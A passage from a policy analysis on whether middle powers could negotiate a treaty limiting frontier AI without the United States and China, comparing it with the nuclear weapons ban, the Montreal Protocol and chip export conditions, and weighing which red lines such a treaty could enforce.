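Many of these countries also gain from having both major powers court them. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran 2026) calls them technological swing states. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, and three weeks later became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. It has also signed the Norwegian and Finnish call. A treaty with penalties for outsiders would force such countries to choose between the treaty and their suppliers, and they might well choose their suppliers.

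### A ban that only sets a norm

The simplest design would copy the nuclear weapons ban. Members would promise never to develop superintelligence, host it on their territory or help anyone else build it. They would hope that the prohibition changed opinion in the countries able to build it. Most members would give up almost nothing by joining, so membership could grow quickly.

A treaty without the United States and China could limit frontier AI mainly through its members' promise not to help develop it. If the Netherlands and Norway joined, a strict interpretation would stop the Dutch government from licensing exports of the machines used to make AI chips, and the Norwegian government from letting its oil fund own shares in AI companies. Governments might interpret the promise more loosely, as some did with the ban on assistance in the cluster munitions treaty.

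### Trade measures and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best-known treaty to restrict trade with non-members. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and they later had to stop exporting the chemicals to them. They also restricted products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-member could avoid these measures by showing that it followed the treaty's rules.

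The Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members kept factories from profiting by moving outside the treaty and selling back to members. They also made staying out more expensive as each new country joined. From 1990, a fund paid poorer countries to switch to substitutes. Every country in the United Nations has since joined. Members can tighten existing controls by a qualified majority vote that binds all of them, without a new round of ratification each time the science changes.

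An example with invented numbers shows how such pressure builds. Suppose a country outside the treaty values free development of a technology at 10 units a year and could lose trade worth 20 units, spread evenly across the rest of the world economy. If the treaty's members make up 15 percent of that economy, the country loses only 3 units by staying out, so it stays out. At 50 percent, its loss equals its gain, and above that it is better off joining. But if the country comes to value the technology at 100 units, because it expects a decisive advantage over its rivals, it would stay out even if every other country joined.

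Countries had little to gain by staying out of the Montreal Protocol on ozone, because chemical companies were developing substitutes. The United States was also a leading supporter. The treaty could not take effect until its members accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, so its trade measures covered a large market from the start. A coalition that started with a small fraction of the world's computing capacity would have much less leverage.

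AI services cross borders over the internet, so they are harder to block than physical goods such as refrigerators. Refusing American or Chinese models would immediately hurt the treaty's members, which have few equivalents of their own. A middle-power agreement could delay this harm by waiting to refuse those models until its membership reached a minimum size, but that would give the leading developers more time.

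### Conditions on sales and chips

A coalition could set conditions for selling AI to its members instead of banning it. The EU already does this in part. Under its AI Act, the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had and what they changed afterwards, and it can eventually fine a company or remove its model from the market. Companies often find it cheaper to follow one large market's rules everywhere than to make a separate product for that market, so these rules can affect people outside it.

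Uuk reports that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves, a weakness the open letter's signatories want fixed. A larger gap is that rules about sales do not apply to a model nobody sells. A company could use its most powerful system internally to design the next one, and offer Europeans a weaker one that passed every test.

Countries in the chip supply chain could sell only to buyers who report large training runs and allow checks. Neither the United States nor China would have to sign, but the American government would probably see the policy as a hostile act by allies, and Chinese companies would have another reason to buy from Huawei. Of the designs available to middle powers, this one could restrain frontier development most directly, but it is probably also the hardest for governments to adopt.

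### Which red lines fit

A red line suits the humanitarian disarmament model when ordinary people can see the harm, compliance by treaty members has some effect, and one violator does not cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint.

| Red line | Who could cross it | What a treaty without the major powers could do | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated child abuse imagery | Anyone with a suitable model | Align criminal laws and remove tools and images | Good |
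| Mass surveillance by AI | Any government | Restrain members and stop them exporting the equipment | Fair |
| Autonomous weapons that target people | Any armed force | Restrain members and build some stigma | Fair |
| AI in the decision to launch nuclear weapons | Nine governments | Put pressure on them | Poor as a ban, useful as a demand |
| AI that improves or copies itself | A few companies, mostly American or Chinese | Restrict their supplies and customers | Poor |

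AI-generated child abuse imagery best suits a campaign modelled on humanitarian disarmament, partly because the law already exists. A 2000 protocol to the UN convention on children's rights requires its parties to criminalize child abuse imagery, whether the abuse is real or simulated. The United States, China and Russia have all joined the protocol. A campaign would therefore extend an accepted rule to new tools, and every country that enforced it would protect some children even if others did not. Software that people can download and run at home would be the hardest to control.

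Mass surveillance has identifiable victims, and a government can stop doing it without waiting for its neighbours. But the governments that rely on it most would stay out of a treaty, and a member could claim its own system was only for catching criminals.

A rule that people must decide on any nuclear launch is short and easy to understand. A coalition promoting it would face little resistance, because every nuclear power has reason to fear an accidental war. The United States, Britain and France committed themselves to human control in 2022, and China affirmed the principle jointly with the United States in 2024. Russia is the most important government that has not done so, and non-nuclear states could usefully press it for a similar promise.

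A ban on self-improving AI, the red line that many campaigners care about most, fits the humanitarian disarmament model worst. Developers already use AI to write software for their next models, so a treaty would have to set a limit on how much of this work AI may do. The work takes place inside companies and causes no casualties for campaigners to document. If it led to superintelligence in the United States or China, restraint by a hundred other countries would not have prevented it.

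### The case for going ahead anyway

Supporters hope first that a treaty would make frontier AI work less respectable. This could matter because AI companies recruit from a small group of specialists, many of whom worry about the technology themselves. Arms makers have rarely depended so heavily on people with doubts about what they were building. But the stigma against landmines grew out of decades of injuries, and it did not stop the United States from sending mines to Ukraine when Ukraine needed them. A belief that China was about to build superintelligence first would probably outweigh much of the disapproval among AI researchers in California.

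A treaty would also produce model laws. Its members would need common definitions, licensing rules and testing standards, which an American legislature could later copy. Governments can write model laws without a treaty, as the EU has done, but a treaty obliges countries to legislate when they would otherwise delay.

The best argument for a treaty without the United States and China may be that its text would be ready after a disaster. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents in September, and it took effect in October. They moved this quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subject the year before. Singapore's proposed trial of incident reporting could serve the same purpose for AI.

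Chernobyl also shows the limits of this argument. The convention required countries to report accidents but did not restrict reactors, and the major nuclear powers helped write it. An AI disaster might also be too severe to leave time for negotiations, or might persuade governments that they needed their own powerful AI for protection.

### What sceptics fear

The most common objection is that the treaty would be symbolic, since it would bind governments that could not build superintelligence anyway. Columnist Gideon Rachman, in Búsqueda's *Las limitaciones del plan de las potencias medias*, sees little chance of Europe or Japan catching up. This objection is fair against a treaty that only renounced superintelligence, but weaker against one that restricted chips, data centres or sales, because members have something to withhold in those areas.

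Sceptics also warn that middle powers would lose influence. The US State Department has said that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while taking part in initiatives "that advance a competing vision for super intelligence", according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. The remark concerned China's organisation, but Washington could apply it to a treaty it disliked. Chatham House considers deliberately aligning with one of the two powers the most coherent strategy for many countries that want secure access to AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises middle powers not to cut valuable ties.

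This objection is weaker since June 2026, when governments that had done nothing to annoy Washington lost access to the best American models overnight. Staying close to a major power may be wise, but it does not guarantee much, and a country with no alternative has little influence to lose.

A separate treaty could also delay the most important agreement, one that includes the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a report that recommends a deal among all the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Negotiating a separate treaty would take up some of diplomats' limited time, and the American and Chinese governments might see a text written without them as an attempt to constrain them. They could also cite it as proof that others were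 dealing with the problem.

So far there has been little agreement between the great powers for a treaty to delay. The presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen in November 2026, but "nothing of significance was agreed", according to Rachman's *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026). The United States still takes some part in wider talks. Its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined President Macron's online meeting on AI risks that month, according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*. European officials also hope Congress will take more interest, now that the Democrats have won both chambers in the midterm elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres.

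On 1 December, several EU ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that Hungary's technology minister wanted the EU to initiate it, while Germany's said Europe needed to catch up in developing advanced models. A coalition could accommodate both aims if it only asked for testing and shared standards. If it tried to stop the most advanced development, its members would first have to agree not to pursue it themselves.
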